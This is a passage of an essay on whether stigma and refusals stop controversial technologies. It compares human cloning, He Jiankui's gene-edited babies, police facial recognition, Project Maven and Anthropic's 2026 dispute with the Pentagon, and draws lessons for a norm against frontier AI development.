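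The norm against human cloning also holds partly because demand is low. Most infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and few people want a copy of themselves enough to risk a disabled child. By contrast, a company in Texas uses the same basic technique to clone dogs for about $50,000 each, because grieving owners will pay and other people find it odd but not abhorrent.

The norm against human reproductive cloning may have slowed medical research on cloned embryos, which many people didn't distinguish from attempts to make babies. But it didn't put dangerous researchers in the lead, and it is hard to see how it made anything else worse.

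### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Scientists around the world had broadly agreed that it was too early to attempt this, and Chinese guidelines forbade it.

Unlike the would-be cloners, He Jiankui did produce babies, but his work was poor. The edits didn't match the natural mutation he wanted to copy, and some of the girls' cells may not have been edited. A careless person could do this with ordinary skills and a willingness to break a rule, because the editing tool CRISPR is cheap, thousands of laboratories use it, and fertility clinics already know how to handle embryos.

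Several American scientists had known of his plans. Some told him privately that they disapproved, but none spoke out publicly. A norm is little use if the people who learn of a violation keep it to themselves, and an AI researcher who hears about a secret project from a friend could do the same.

The response was much firmer once the experiment became public. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, and China then made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. For several years nobody else announced an edited baby. Without the norm there would probably have been more than three such children by then, so I don't think selective compliance made things worse here.

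Since 2025, investors have begun to challenge the taboo again. Start-ups such as Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have set out to edit embryos against inherited disease. Preventive raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, and said it would do only laboratory research until it could show that editing was safe. These companies work openly, unlike He, and have real scientists, unlike Clonaid. They can't yet run a clinical trial in the United States, because Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering one, but a determined company could look for a country without such a rule.

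### AI companies that refused customers

AI companies have also turned down work that they or their employees thought was wrong. These refusals concern how customers use AI, not whether anyone should build it, but they are the most direct evidence of who takes on work that an AI company refuses.

#### Police facial recognition

In June 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, three large companies limited their sales of facial recognition within four days of one another. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon banned police from using its product for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell to American police departments until Congress passed a law regulating the technology.

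Clearview AI carried on letting police search for a stranger's face among billions of photographs it had copied from social media and other websites without permission. The company said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its service by January 2020, and about 2,400 by that August.

Clearview was already growing quickly before the pledges, so these figures are weak evidence that the pledges let careless companies take over. IBM and Microsoft had few police customers to give up, and specialist suppliers such as NEC and Idemia kept selling, so the police lost very little that Clearview could replace. If IBM, Microsoft and Amazon had stayed, police would probably have had Amazon's product as well as Clearview's.

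The law has affected Clearview more than disapproval has. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States, and not to sell to Illinois police for five years. Several European regulators have fined it, though it disputes their authority. IBM, which had complied with the norm, later signed a contract in 2023 worth about £55 million to build a biometrics system for the British government.

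#### Project Maven

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would let the contract lapse, and promised not to build AI for weapons.

Google's staff had argued about what the military did with their software. After Google left Project Maven, Palantir took over much of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft took parts of it. Palantir, a data company, had long worked for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and its chief executive criticised Google for leaving. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of Maven, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion.

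Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. That July, it joined Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in taking Pentagon work on AI for national security (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). A company that refuses a customer will keep being tempted to change its mind while its rivals are paid for the work.

#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

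By early 2026, Anthropic was more involved in military work than most people would expect of a company known for caution. Claude was running on classified systems, including Maven, though Anthropic's contracts forbade using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused on the 26th. The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

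*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the classified work and all of the Maven work to other companies, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. Nobody denies that the work moved, but Michael was a party to the dispute and had every reason to praise the replacements.

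Each side has so far won once in court. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, but left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. In September an appeals court upheld a separate label under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would.

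This case fits the objection best. The developer with the best safety grade refused, and within months the military had replaced it with companies that included xAI, which has an F. The military also seems to have wanted less caution. Biddle (2026) found in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that it had asked for a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

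It is less clear that Anthropic's refusal made the outcome worse. If Amodei had accepted Hegseth's terms, the Pentagon could have used Claude in the same ways it can now use other models. But the refusal removed a supplier that was willing to ask questions. Anthropic had raised concerns about the use of its technology in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, according to press reports the company submitted to the court. The next supplier may ask fewer questions. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

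The Pentagon could easily replace Anthropic because OpenAI and xAI already had working models. But a norm against frontier development would apply to models that nobody has built yet, so a replacement developer would have to do the research, not just sign the contract. Anthropic, a careful developer, also kept its place at the frontier after refusing the Pentagon, though it lost a customer.

### What separates the cases

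| Case | Who complied | Who carried on | Did they have the means? | Was the result worse than without the stigma or refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Harvard's SCoPEx team | Make Sunsets, Stardust | Not without a powerful government | Probably for public knowledge, not for the climate so far |
| Human cloning | Mainstream laboratories | Clonaid, Antinori, Zavos | No | No |
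| Gene-edited babies | Nearly all scientists | He Jiankui | Yes | Probably not |
| Police facial recognition | IBM, Amazon, Microsoft | Clearview, NEC, Idemia | Yes | Little different |
| Project Maven | Google, until 2025 | Palantir, Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Perhaps slightly |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Anthropic | OpenAI, xAI, Google | Yes | Perhaps slightly |

Cost only partly explains which of these projects went ahead. Editing an embryo is cheap enough that one man did it, while cooling the planet needs a fleet of aircraft, which no company could manage alone. But Project Maven was expensive and still went ahead without Google, because the Pentagon was paying. Frontier training costs too much for a cult or a lone scientist, so an AI equivalent of Clonaid is unlikely, but Meta and xAI can afford it.

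The need for tacit skill held back cloning for longer than the need for money would have. The few people who knew how to do it agreed with the norm against it, and those who disagreed couldn't learn without them. AI developers rely on tacit skill too, but thousands of people have it, they move between companies, and many of them don't accept a norm against frontier development. Even if every worried researcher left, Meta would still have people who know how to train a large model.

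Whether a stigmatised technology continues seems to depend most on whether it has buyers. Cloning had almost none, and it stopped. Police forces and the Pentagon wanted what they were buying and quickly found another seller. Stardust falls in between because it has investors, but no government has yet bought its product. More than a billion people already use AI and governments compete for it, so demand for frontier development looks much more like demand for the Pentagon's Maven project than demand for cloning.

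Law helped in several cases, though it often moved the activity instead of ending it. Mexico's announcement of a ban on solar geoengineering led Make Sunsets to move its launches to Nevada. Prison stopped He Jiankui, and the Illinois settlement closed much of the private market to Clearview. In Anthropic's case, the government used the law against the company for refusing.

The stigma against cloning people also had the advantage of starting early. Politicians and scientists condemned human cloning within days of hearing about Dolly, when no company had revenue from it to protect and no investor expected any. Miller published his call for stigma against AI in 2023, after ChatGPT had reached 100 million users.
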